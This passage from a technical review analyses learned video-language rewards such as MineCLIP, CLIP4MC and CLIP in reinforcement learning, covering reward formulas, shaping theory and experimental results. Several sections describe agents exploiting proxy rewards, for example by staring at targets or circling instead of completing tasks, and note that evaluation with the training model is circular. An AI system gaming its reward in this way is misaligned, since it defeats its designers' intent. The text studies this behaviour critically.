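|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of 0.30 | 60 | 6 | more than 54 |
| Raw P | 120 | 12 | more than 108 |
| DIRECT | 80 | 8 | more than 72 |
| DELTA | 0.4 | 0.4 | more than 0 |

DELTA doesn't correct the score itself, so an agent can still maximise the total by finding whatever view gives the highest $P$ and making sure the episode ends there.

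### Potential-based shaping

DELTA closely resembles a method with a mathematical guarantee. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide an agent towards a task's original reward. Careless shaping can change what the agent should do. Klassen's lecture slides on the paper (*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016) cite a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded an agent on a bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

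Klassen illustrates the flaw with a small example in which every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each step in the right direction gives an extra 3. A step forward and a step back then give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever by going back and forth, without reaching the goal. The solution is to assign every state a number, called its potential, and to reward the agent for changes in potential. Stepping back now loses the 3 that the agent gained by stepping forward, so the round trip gives a total of −2, the same as without shaping.

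In general, with potential $\Phi$ and discount factor $\gamma$, the shaping reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ to the task's reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof works because the discounted shaping rewards cancel along any sequence of states:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

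The agent cannot influence the starting state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every policy. In a task that never ends, the other term shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

With $P$ as the potential and no discounting, DELTA is exactly this shaping reward. With discounting it contains something extra. Writing $P'$ for the new probability and $P$ for the old one,

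$$P' - P = (\gamma P' - P) + (1-\gamma)P'$$

The first part is potential-based shaping, and the second is the raw-probability reward multiplied by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second part adds 0.006 to the reward for a step spent looking at a sheep with $P' = 0.6$. This is small compared with the 0.4 per step from DIRECT, and a success bonus easily outweighs it.

If DELTA is the only reward, however, it has exactly the same optimal policies as raw $P$ in an endless task, because neither adding the shaping part nor multiplying a reward by 0.01 changes which policy is best. Any advantage of DELTA must come from the limited length of episodes or from how easily an imperfect learner can use the reward.

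Limited episode length matters because it gives the final $P$ extra weight. In a 200-step episode with $\gamma = 0.99$, the final $P$ has a weight of about 0.14 in DELTA's discounted total, while each $P$ between the first and the last has a weight of at most 0.01. An agent therefore gains more from having the portal in full view at the end than at any other moment.

The hidden extra reward may also make learning easier. Müller and Kudenko show that true potential-based shaping with a positive potential gives a negative reward for very small improvements. At $P = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, any rise in $P$ of less than about 0.006 would give the agent a negative reward, even though it had moved closer. DELTA gives a positive reward for every rise.

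### The conditions of the theorem

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policies for an existing reward, so the task must already have one. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the guarantee does not apply when a learned reward replaces the task's own. Fan and colleagues add a success reward on Programmatic tasks, but on Creative tasks the agent's only reward is MineCLIP's score. Purely potential-based shaping would be useless there, because every policy would earn the same total. DELTA can teach an agent to find a portal only because it is not purely potential-based.

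Shaping can change the best policy when episodes end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that it changes the total reward for an episode of $N$ steps by $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the agent can influence the first term through its choice of final state $s_N$. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. One earns a reward of 100 and has a potential $\Phi$ of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaped rewards are about 110 and 990, so an agent maximizing them would choose the state that earns nothing.

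The solution is to set the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends, even if it ends because time has run out. The reward at the last step then cancels everything the agent gained from the potential. DELTA has no such final correction, so the agent keeps what it gained if the episode ends with the target in view. When the task is to hunt a cow, DELTA could even penalize success, because the cow disappears when the agent kills it. In an undiscounted version of the running example, a fall in $P$ from 0.6 to 0.2 at that moment would reduce the reward by 0.4, so the success reward would have to exceed 0.4 to make up for it. That is still far less than the 72 under DIRECT.

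Ng and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the potential depends only on the current state, whereas MineCLIP's score depends on the last 16 frames. Treating those frames as part of the state solves this. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the result for potentials that depend on the history of states. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends it to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables in episodic tasks, subject to a condition on how the episode ends. The 16-frame window therefore doesn't break the guarantee, as long as the model and the prompts stay fixed during training.

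It can still make learning harder. Fan and colleagues' agent receives only the current frame and its own position, direction, surrounding blocks and last action, so it does not see most of the video that determines its reward. When it turns towards a sheep, the first new clip contains one frame with the sheep and up to 15 without. The score may keep rising for several steps after the turn, and DELTA then rewards whatever the agent is doing at the time. The theorem concerns which policies are best and does not guarantee that an agent will find them quickly.

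### The MineDojo ablation

Fan and colleagues compared three of the formulas on four animal tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful test episodes, averaged over three training runs with 200 episodes each, and the spread between runs.

| Task | DIRECT | Raw P | DELTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk Cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 8.6 ± 1.2 | 7.6 ± 5.2 |
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
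| Shear Sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 0.8 ± 0.6 | 1.8 ± 1.5 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

DIRECT had the highest average on every task. The result for Hunt Cow is clear, but the three Milk Cow runs differed so much that their average of 64.5 percent is weak evidence of what another run would achieve. All three formulas mostly failed on the sheep tasks.

The gap between DIRECT and raw $P$ is surprising, since the formulas differ only in the subtraction and the cut-off at zero. Subtracting a constant matters when success ends the episode, because it reduces the reward the agent gives up by finishing early. When no relevant animal is in view, the cut-off removes small variations in $P$ that would otherwise reward the agent at random. The ablation does not separate these effects.

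DELTA's failure is easier to reconcile with what it rewards. $P$ rises when a cow wanders into view and falls when it wanders off, so the agent gains and loses reward through the animal's movements. DIRECT rewards the agent for as long as the cow is in view, and the agent has to follow a fleeing cow to keep it in view, which also brings the cow within reach. The same continuing reward is harmful with a portal, which stays in view without any effort. Fan and colleagues accordingly used DIRECT for animals and monsters and DELTA for their four Creative tasks. They report that DELTA worked better with static objects, but they published figures only for the animals.

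DELTA also needs a score that rises as the agent gets closer. If $P$ jumps to 0.6 when a portal appears on the horizon and then stays at 0.6, DELTA gives no reward for walking up to the portal. Jiang and colleagues argue that agents most need distinct rewards when the target is far away.

The right formula therefore depends on the task as well as the model. *RL-GPT* supplements DIRECT with a reward based on the true distance to the target, read from the simulator, and the form of this reward varies by task. In combat, the agent receives a reward only when it gets closer to the target than it has been before in the episode, so it gains nothing by lingering or by retreating and returning. Mining a block takes several steps at close range, so the agent receives a reward of 2 for every step it spends within a distance of 1.5.

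## Training experiments in Minecraft

Fan and colleagues trained agents with MineCLIP's reward on 12 MineDojo tasks and reported that it worked about as well as hand-written rewards. Other groups have since trained agents with the same released model. Their success rates on the same tasks differ so much from the original ones that the training set-up seems to matter as much as the model.

### Twelve tasks and five rewards

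The tasks form three groups of four, and one agent per group learned all four tasks. In the animal group, the agent starts near cows, sheep and pigs with the right tool in hand, and must act on the animal named in the prompt. In the combat group, it has a diamond sword, a shield and full armour, and fights a spider, a zombie, a zombie pigman or an enderman. The Creative tasks in the last group are finding a nether portal, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying carpet in a house.

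Training alternated between proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps using episodes the agent has just played, and self-imitation. During PPO, the agent chooses actions partly at random, which makes the camera jerk about. Fan and colleagues report that the resulting video looks so unlike human play that the quality of MineCLIP's reward drops significantly. They therefore added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's choice of actions.

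The experiments compared five rewards. Two came from MineCLIP, one with the attention aggregator and one with the averaging aggregator. The third was a hand-written dense reward that used the simulator's data. For milking a cow, it gave the agent a reward for getting closer to the cow than before, plus 200 for the milk. For hunting and combat, it also gave 5 for every valid hit. The fourth rewarded only success, and the fifth used OpenAI's original CLIP, without training on Minecraft. The tables show the percentage of successful episodes for each group of tasks, averaged over three training runs with 200 test episodes each, and the spread between runs. The Creative tasks have no hand-written or success reward.

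| Reward | Milk Cow | Hunt Cow | Shear Sheep | Hunt Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.4 |
| Hand-written | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 41.9 ± 33.0 |
| Original CLIP | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MineCLIP, averaging | 6.5 ± 3.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.6 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MineCLIP, attention | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 8.1 ± 4.1 |

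| Reward | Combat Spider | Combat Zombie | Combat Pigman | Combat Enderman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 47.8 ± 33.8 | 8.8 ± 12.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Hand-written | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| Original CLIP | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MineCLIP, averaging | 60.1 ± 42.5 | 72.3 ± 6.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MineCLIP, attention | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

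| Reward | Find Nether Portal | Find Ocean | Dig Hole | Lay Carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 26.3 ± 32.6 | 9.9 ± 14.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MineCLIP, averaging | 89.8 ± 5.7 | 54.3 ± 40.7 | 88.1 ± 13.3 | 98.8 ± 1.0 |
| MineCLIP, attention | 37.4 ± 40.8 | 33.4 ± 45.6 | 91.6 ± 5.9 | 97.6 ± 1.9 |

The best evidence for MineCLIP is the comparison with agents trained on the success reward alone. Those agents almost never hunted a cow, while agents that also received MineCLIP's score did so in 83.5 percent of episodes. The gains on Milk Cow and Combat Zombie are also large. The averaging model failed on all four animal tasks despite having the same encoders and training videos, so the benefit depends on details of the model.

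### The claim of parity

Fan and colleagues used a paired t-test over the eight Programmatic tasks to compare the attention version of MineCLIP with the hand-written rewards. This test measures whether the average difference is large relative to how much the differences vary between tasks. The p-value was 0.40, so they concluded that the two methods are comparable.

A high p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if the two methods were equal, not that they are equal. The hand-written rewards were 7.4 percentage points better than MineCLIP's on average, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the same test runs from 27 points better to 12 points worse, so the data are also compatible with a wide range of differences. To show equivalence, Fan and colleagues would have had to choose a margin, such as 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies within it.

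The average also combines large differences in opposite directions. MineCLIP was 35 points ahead on Hunt Cow, but 40 points behind on Shear Sheep and 34 behind on Hunt Sheep. Every agent failed at Combat Enderman, which brings the average difference closer to zero.

Fan and colleagues also write that MineCLIP beat the hand-written reward on three tasks, by up to 73 percent, which is the relative gain from 48.3 to 83.5 on Hunt Cow. The attention model beat the hand-written reward on only two tasks, Hunt Cow and Milk Cow, so the third must be Combat Zombie, where the averaging model beat it.

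Three training runs are also very few when the results vary this much. The hand-written reward scored 48.3 ± 35.9 on Hunt Cow, roughly what two runs near 73 percent and one complete failure would produce. Testing each agent for 200 episodes measures that agent's ability precisely but gives little information about how the next training run would turn out.

On Programmatic tasks, the agents trained with MineCLIP also received the success reward, and no condition used MineCLIP's score alone. The results therefore show that the score can guide an agent towards success as the game defines it, but not that it can replace the game's check for success. The policy received the agent's position and the surrounding blocks as well as the image. All five conditions shared these inputs, so the comparison between rewards is still fair, but an agent that sees only the screen might learn less.

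A follow-up experiment in the same paper helps explain the weak results on sheep. Fan and colleagues trained a single agent on all 12 tasks to imitate successful episodes from the earlier training. Shear Sheep rose from 12.1 to 73.5 percent and Hunt Sheep from 8.1 to 27.0, while Hunt Cow fell from 83.5 to 46.8. The original agents had evidently sheared enough sheep during training to provide good examples, but had not learned to do it reliably. For Shear Sheep, imitating episodes selected by actual success worked much better than training on the score and the success reward together.

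In the second experiment, this agent, which had already learned to hunt, got a little extra training on "hunt pig" with MineCLIP's reward, and its success rate rose from 1.3 to 46.0 percent. A new agent with the same reward and the same small amount of practice stayed at zero.

### When the learned reward does worse than none

On Combat Spider, agents trained with the success reward alone reached a success rate of 47.8 percent, while all three runs with the original CLIP ended at zero. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's scores mislead the agent, and are therefore worse than no guidance, because Minecraft's creatures look too different from real ones.

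This is plausible because a spider comes to the agent and attacks it. A well-armoured agent that swings its sword at random will sometimes win, and can learn from those wins. A misleading dense reward, given at every step, can teach the agent to do something else before it has won often enough to learn to fight.

The evidence is thin, however. Two runs at about 72 percent and one at zero would give the figure of 47.8 ± 33.8, so a run could apparently fail even without CLIP. On six tasks, the success reward alone achieved almost nothing, so adding CLIP could hardly have made the results worse. Fan and colleagues mention adding the success reward only when they describe MineCLIP. If the agents trained with CLIP did not receive it, the comparison does not isolate the effect of CLIP's scores. Fan and colleagues also do not describe what these agents did instead of fighting.

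### Creative tasks and circular evaluation

The game cannot check whether an agent has completed a Creative task, so Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP to do so. For each task, human judges assembled 100 successful and 100 failed episodes. The researchers split these into a high and a low cluster by average MineCLIP score, then counted any episode scoring above the midpoint between the clusters' centres as a success. On these 200 episodes, the resulting classifications agreed closely with the human labels.

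On these tasks, MineCLIP's score was also the agents' only reward. If an agent had found a high-scoring view for "dig a hole" without digging, it would have received a high reward in training and then passed the test. Agreement on 200 recordings cannot rule this out, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that none of the recordings show. The portal task includes going through the portal, but an agent that stands in front of it could also reach a high average score.

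The comparison with the original CLIP has the same flaw, because the agents trained on CLIP's score were evaluated with MineCLIP. Their zeros on Dig Hole and Lay Carpet show that they did not raise MineCLIP's score, but not that they dug no holes. MineCLIP's success rates of 91.6 and 97.6 percent may well be accurate, but a person would have to watch the trained agents to confirm them.

Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of evaluation for CLIP4MC. They trained agents to dig a hole, using either CLIP4MC or MineCLIP as the reward, then ran each agent for 100 episodes and scored the episodes with MineCLIP. The agents trained with MineCLIP scored highest, as expected, since they were tested on the same reward they were trained on. The agents trained with CLIP4MC came second, well above agents that acted at random. Jiang and colleagues could only estimate a success rate because Fan and colleagues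 had not published their threshold for success.

In *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Lu (2024) measured progress on these two tasks without MineCLIP, by recording how deep an agent had dug and how many carpets it had laid. Both increased over the episode for agents trained with Jiang and Lu's own reward, described below. Depth does not show whether the hole is well placed, but an agent cannot increase it just by finding a view that MineCLIP scores highly.

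### CLIP4MC's agents

Jiang and colleagues compared three rewards on eight Programmatic tasks: CLIP4MC, the official MineCLIP, and a MineCLIP retrained on their cleaned videos. All three used the DIRECT formula. The agents learned each task separately, with four training runs of a million steps each. The researchers used PPO without self-imitation or the penalty for abrupt changes, because plain PPO already performed well.

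The balance between the rewards was very different from that in the previous section's staring example. The agent received 100 for success, and the learned reward was multiplied by 0.1. DIRECT gives less than 1 per step before this scaling, so even 500 steps with a perfect score would add up to less than 50. The same scaling in the staring example would lower the success bonus needed to make shearing at step 20 better than staring from above 72 to just over 7. Jiang and colleagues chose the factor of 0.1 after trying three values on two tasks, milking a cow and hunting a cow.

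The table gives success rates in percent, with the standard error over the four runs.

| Task | CLIP4MC | MineCLIP, retrained | MineCLIP, official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.5 ± 2.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 0.5 |
| Shear wool | 74.6 ± 2.1 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 73.2 ± 1.8 |
| Combat a spider | 85.8 ± 0.9 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 82.7 ± 2.5 |
| Combat a zombie | 70.4 ± 8.3 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 57.4 ± 3.7 |
| Hunt a cow | 39.8 ± 2.5 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 11.6 ± 11.1 |
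| Hunt a sheep | 45.9 ± 7.2 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 28.5 ± 16.7 |
| Hunt a pig | 30.6 ± 8.4 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 1.5 ± 0.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 26.1 ± 3.5 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The choice of model hardly matters on the first four tasks, where the agent can milk or shear the animal in one go, or monsters come to the agent. In the hunting tasks, the animal runs away after the first blow, so the agent has to chase it and strike again. CLIP4MC has the highest average on every hunting task, and it clearly leads the official MineCLIP on pigs and chickens. Agents trained with the official model tended to look at the sky on the chicken task.

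The benefit of the swaps, CLIP4MC's special training step, is less certain. The retrained MineCLIP differs from CLIP4MC only in that it was trained without them, and the gap between the two is at least twice its standard error only on hunting cows. Jiang and colleagues also selected the versions of CLIP4MC and the retrained MineCLIP that did best on reinforcement-learning tasks, an advantage the official model did not have.

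The effect of cleaning the data is similarly uneven. Agents hunted cows successfully 4.0 percent of the time with a MineCLIP trained on a random sample of the original clips, and 17.3 percent with one trained on the fully cleaned data. For milking and shearing, the success rates after a million steps differed by about three points. Selecting clips with large, visible objects mainly sped up learning to hunt cows. After half a million steps, the success rate was 15.6 percent with this selection and 0.7 percent without it. After a million steps, the rates were 17.3 and 12.1 percent, with standard errors above 10 points.

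No agent in this comparison trained on the success reward alone, so the table does not show how much any learned reward contributed. Jiang and Lu, two of the same researchers, included such an agent in their own study.

### COPL and the focal reward

Jiang and Lu's method, COPL (CLIP-guided Object-grounded Policy Learning), uses MineCLIP to locate the target object in the current frame instead of matching the whole clip to the instruction. GPT-4 first identifies the target object in the instruction, such as the cow in "hunt a cow in plains with a diamond sword". A modified MineCLIP then compares each square of the frame with the object's name and other common words, as in CLIP4MC's estimates of target size. Squares are set to 0 if the object's probability is below 0.2 or another word fits better, and to 1 otherwise.

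The result is a map $m$ of $H$ rows and $W$ columns that marks the target. The focal reward multiplies each entry by a weight that is highest in the middle of the screen, and takes the average:

$$r = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,k_{ij}, \qquad k_{ij} = e^{-(a^2 + b^2)/2}$$

Here $a$ is the square's vertical distance from the centre of the map, in thirds of the map's height, and $b$ is its horizontal distance, in thirds of the width. On MineCLIP's grid of 10 by 16 squares, a square next to the centre has a weight of about 0.98 and one in the corner about 0.15. The agent therefore gets more reward by approaching the cow and by turning to face it. Facing it matters because a Minecraft player can only hit or use what is under the crosshair.

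The weighting also keeps the agent from trying to look at two animals at once. With two cows nearby, agents succeeded in 67.0 percent of episodes with the weights and 14.5 percent without them. For sheep, the figures were 82.3 percent and 59.8 percent.

In one cow-milking episode shown by Jiang and Lu, the focal reward rises from 0.029 to 0.046 and then 0.071 as the agent approaches the cow, while MineCLIP's reward goes from 0.856 to 0.574 and then 0.600. They describe MineCLIP's reward as uncorrelated with distance, but their larger sample shows a correlation, though a weaker one than the focal reward's. Across 10,000 steps per task, the rank correlation between reward and distance was between −0.37 and −0.59 for MineCLIP and between −0.70 and −0.84 for the focal reward, where −1 would mean that the reward always rises as the agent gets closer.

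The experiments tested both rewards on four hunting tasks, with four training runs per task and at most 200 steps per episode. In every condition, the agent received a reward of 100 for killing the right animal. The novelty reward in the table is given for views the agent has not seen before.

| Reward | Cow | Sheep | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 2.5 ± 3.0 | 0.5 ± 0.6 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
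| Novelty | 3.5 ± 3.0 | 28.8 ± 23.0 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 4.8 ± 1.5 |
| MineCLIP | 3.8 ± 4.8 | 5.3 ± 2.9 | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Focal | 71.3 ± 9.7 | 68.8 ± 25.3 | 58.3 ± 7.8 | 29.5 ± 10.9 |

Adding MineCLIP's score to the success reward gained at most four points over the success reward alone, and Jiang and Lu report that agents trained with the score tended to stare at the target from a distance. Agents learned all four skills when the reward instead used the same network only to locate the animal. MineCLIP had therefore learned the appearance of cows well enough for hunting, and the problem was reducing a whole clip and a whole sentence to one score.

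Jiang and Lu also tried rewarding the agent for changes in the focal reward, as DELTA does for MineCLIP, and report that this worked badly. However, their figures for it are identical to those for the novelty reward in the table above, including the spread between runs, which looks like a copying error.

The focal reward does not depend on the verb in the task description. "Milk a cow" and "hunt a cow" have the same target, so they produce the same map and the same reward, and the agent learns what to do with the cow only from the success reward. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that they give up some of MineCLIP's theoretical generality for better results on tasks with a definite target. The method offers little help with tasks that have no such target, such as building a house. These tasks also lack an automatic check for success, so they are the ones that most need a learned reward.

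### Different results with the same model

Four studies have trained agents on several of the same tasks with the attention version of MineCLIP. The table lists their success rates in percent.

| Task | Fan and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Jiang and Lu | *VLM-AR3L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt Cow | 83.5 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 9 |
| Hunt Sheep | 8.1 | 28.5 | 5.3 | – |
| Milk Cow | 64.5 | 84.1 | – | 31 |
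| Shear Sheep | 12.1 | 73.2 | – | 20 |
| Combat Spider | 80.5 | 82.7 | – | 11 |

The original study had its best result on Hunt Cow, but none of the other three reproduced it. The original study failed on Shear Sheep, whereas the CLIP4MC experiments succeeded. These differences do not show that the 2022 figures were wrong, because none of the later studies repeated the original procedure exactly. Only Fan and colleagues used self-imitation, which lets an agent learn repeatedly from a rare success and may explain their result on Hunt Cow. The larger weight on success may explain the improvement on Shear Sheep, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

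The last column comes from *VLM-AR3L*, the only study that shares no authors with the others. It compares its own method with several rewards on four MineDojo tasks. Its agents saw only the screen, and those with a learned reward got no bonus for success. MineCLIP's reward was its raw score for the goal, not a probability calculated against negative prompts.

| Task | Success only | Original CLIP | MineCLIP |
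|---|---|---|---|
| Combat Spider | 84 ± 10 | 59 ± 16 | 11 ± 9 |
| Milk Cow | 37 ± 1 | 37 ± 0 | 31 ± 9 |
| Shear Sheep | 47 ± 9 | 40 ± 16 | 20 ± 0 |
| Hunt Cow | 15 ± 13 | 2 ± 2 | 9 ± 8 |

Here MineCLIP did worse than the success reward on every task and worse than the original CLIP on three of the four. On Combat Spider, the ranking of the two models has reversed since 2022. Agents trained with the original CLIP now fight reasonably well, while those trained with MineCLIP do far worse than those trained with the success reward. The tasks were learnable in this set-up, since agents succeeded in 52 to 95 percent of episodes with the rewards that *VLM-AR3L* proposes, which are trained on image comparisons made by the generative model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

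This is still a poor test of MineCLIP as its designers intended it to be used, because it leaves out the negative prompts, the success reward and self-imitation. Using the raw score as a reward at every step can also encourage an agent to delay success. The figures are rough, since they come from the best checkpoint of each of three runs, with a stated five test episodes per checkpoint. The study reports 37 percent for Milk Cow with no spread between runs, but a run tested on five episodes can only score a multiple of 20 percent, so the averaging must have differed from the description.

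### Other uses of the score

Some later projects adapted MineCLIP's reward. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) trains an agent to collect items. It smooths MineCLIP's score over time, subtracts a minimum level, and gives a reward only when the result is higher than at any earlier point in the episode, so an agent that keeps looking at a tree soon stops getting rewards. The agent gets an additional reward of 1 for putting the item in its inventory. *FOUNDER* (2025) includes a baseline agent that learns from recorded play labeled with the DIRECT formula. Because this agent does not act in the game during training, it cannot seek out new views that score well.

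Researchers have also continued to use MineCLIP's score to measure results. *Open-World Reinforcement Learning over Long Short-Term Imagination* (2024) reports that its agents reach higher MineCLIP values than those of DreamerV3, a competing method. It takes this only as a sign that its agents find relevant targets sooner, and measures success separately. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey, goes further and says that the reward "excels at capturing correct behaviour on a wide collection of tasks", with "Combat zombie" as its example. Agents did learn to fight zombies with this reward, but the hunting results do not support such a general claim.

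Developers can avoid the problem when they have access to the game state. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026), a Minecraft agent, counts an item-collecting task as complete when the inventory has gained the required number of items. It also rewards changes in a measure of progress, so the agent cannot collect the same reward again by staying where it is. This kind of reward needs no video model, but it works only for goals that a programmer can define using the game's data.

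## Training experiments outside Minecraft

MineCLIP learned from 640,000 clips of Minecraft, the game its agents played. Few environments have this much narrated video, so the approach would be much more useful if a model trained on ordinary photographs or household videos could provide the reward. Several groups have tried this since 2023. Their agents learned some tasks from a single sentence, including poses that nobody had written a reward function for, but failed at others that seem no harder.

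### Eight poses from eight sentences

The only reward Rocamonde and colleagues gave a simulated humanoid robot was an ordinary CLIP model's similarity score for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The simulator has a built-in reward for standing up, based on the height of the robot's centre of mass, but none for kneeling or doing the splits. For each of eight poses, they used the first sentence they tried and trained the robot for 10 million steps, in episodes of 100 steps.

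| Pose | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

One author judged 100 episodes per pose, counting an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. For each pose, all 100 episodes came from the saved version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward in any of four training runs, so the table does not show how many of the four runs succeeded. But this selection makes the five perfect results better evidence that the reward favors the intended pose. If an agent had found some other pose that scored higher than kneeling, the researchers would have picked that agent, and the success rate would have been low.

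The failures probably have different causes. The robot has round feet, so standing on one leg may be physically impossible in the simulator. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP cannot distinguish such small differences in posture. Rewording the sentences, tuning the training and using the goal-baseline projection did not help much, and stronger projection settings made the results worse.

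### More realistic pictures

The success rate for kneeling depended on how the simulator drew the scene. With the original graphics and camera, the agent succeeded in 36 percent of episodes. More realistic colours for the robot and the background raised this to 91 percent. Also fixing the camera in place, angled slightly down at the robot, raised it to 100 percent. The robot, the task and the CLIP model stayed the same, so the reward improved only because the pictures were easier for CLIP to interpret.

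The same effect appeared in MountainCar, a simpler task in which the agent has to drive a car out of a valley to a flag at the top of a hill. In the standard version, which is drawn very plainly, CLIP's score was highest in roughly the right place but rose too unevenly for the agent to learn from. When Rocamonde and colleagues added textures to the car and the mountain and applied the goal-baseline projection, the score rose along the slope. Agents then succeeded every time with most settings of the projection.

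Training succeeded with the standard graphics in CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. A CartPole episode normally ends when the pole falls, so even a constant positive reward at every step would teach the agent to keep the pole up. The researchers removed this rule so that the agent could learn only from differences in CLIP's score.

### Model size and EPIC distance

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling experiment with four CLIP models of increasing size, using two training runs for each. Agents trained with the largest, ViT-bigG-14, succeeded in 100 percent of episodes, while those trained with the other three never succeeded.

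They also compared the four models without training any agents, using EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance, which measures how much two reward functions disagree:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1 - \rho\big(C(R_1),\, C(R_2)\big)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen set of steps. $C$ puts each reward into a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, because such shaping does not change which policies are best. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant does not change the correlation. The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

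For kneeling, the calculation becomes simple. CLIP's score depends only on the current image, and the true reward is a human label, 1 for kneeling and 0 for anything else. The standard form then only subtracts each reward's average, which leaves the correlation unchanged:

$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma}\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of images that show kneeling, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are CLIP's average scores for those images and for the rest, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all its scores. The distance is therefore small if CLIP separates the two groups cleanly.

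The distance fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. One could not have predicted from this trend that agents would fail completely with the third model and succeed completely with the fourth.

One reason for the mismatch is that a correlation averages over all the images, while an agent looks for the highest score it can reach. Suppose 50 of 100 labelled images show kneeling, and two hypothetical models score the images as follows.

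| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling images | all 0.30 | 25 at 0.30, 25 at 0.22 |
| Other images | 49 at 0.20, one at 0.32 | all 0.20 |
| Correlation with the labels | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| EPIC distance | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Highest-scoring pose | not kneeling | kneeling |

Model A has a much better EPIC distance. But if the robot can hold the pose in the one image that scores 0.32, an agent trained with model A will learn that pose instead of kneeling. This example contradicts Rocamonde and colleagues' claim that the quality of the best policy under CLIP's reward depends entirely on the correlation.

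The EPIC distance also depends on the images used to compute it. Rocamonde and colleagues collected them from the training run in which the largest model gave its highest reward. An agent trained with a smaller model maximizes a different reward and may end up in poses that appear nowhere in these images. If the smaller model gives those poses too high a reward, its EPIC distance will not reflect the error.

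The success criterion can also make gradual progress look like a jump, because a robot that kneels for 49 of 100 steps counts as a failure. But it does not fully explain the jump here, since the underlying labels also differed starkly between the two largest models. EPIC distance can still rank models with little compute, but researchers have to train an agent to find out whether a model is good enough.

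### A simulated home and an Android phone

Baumli and colleagues tested ordinary CLIP models on a much wider range of goals. In Playhouse, a simulated home seen from the agent's viewpoint, the three sets of tasks were finding an object, lifting an object, and picking up an object and placing it near another. On an emulated Android phone, one set of tasks was to open any of ten common apps, and the other added fifty less familiar apps. They trained an agent for each set, giving it the goal as text and using only the thresholded reward of 0 or 1 described earlier.

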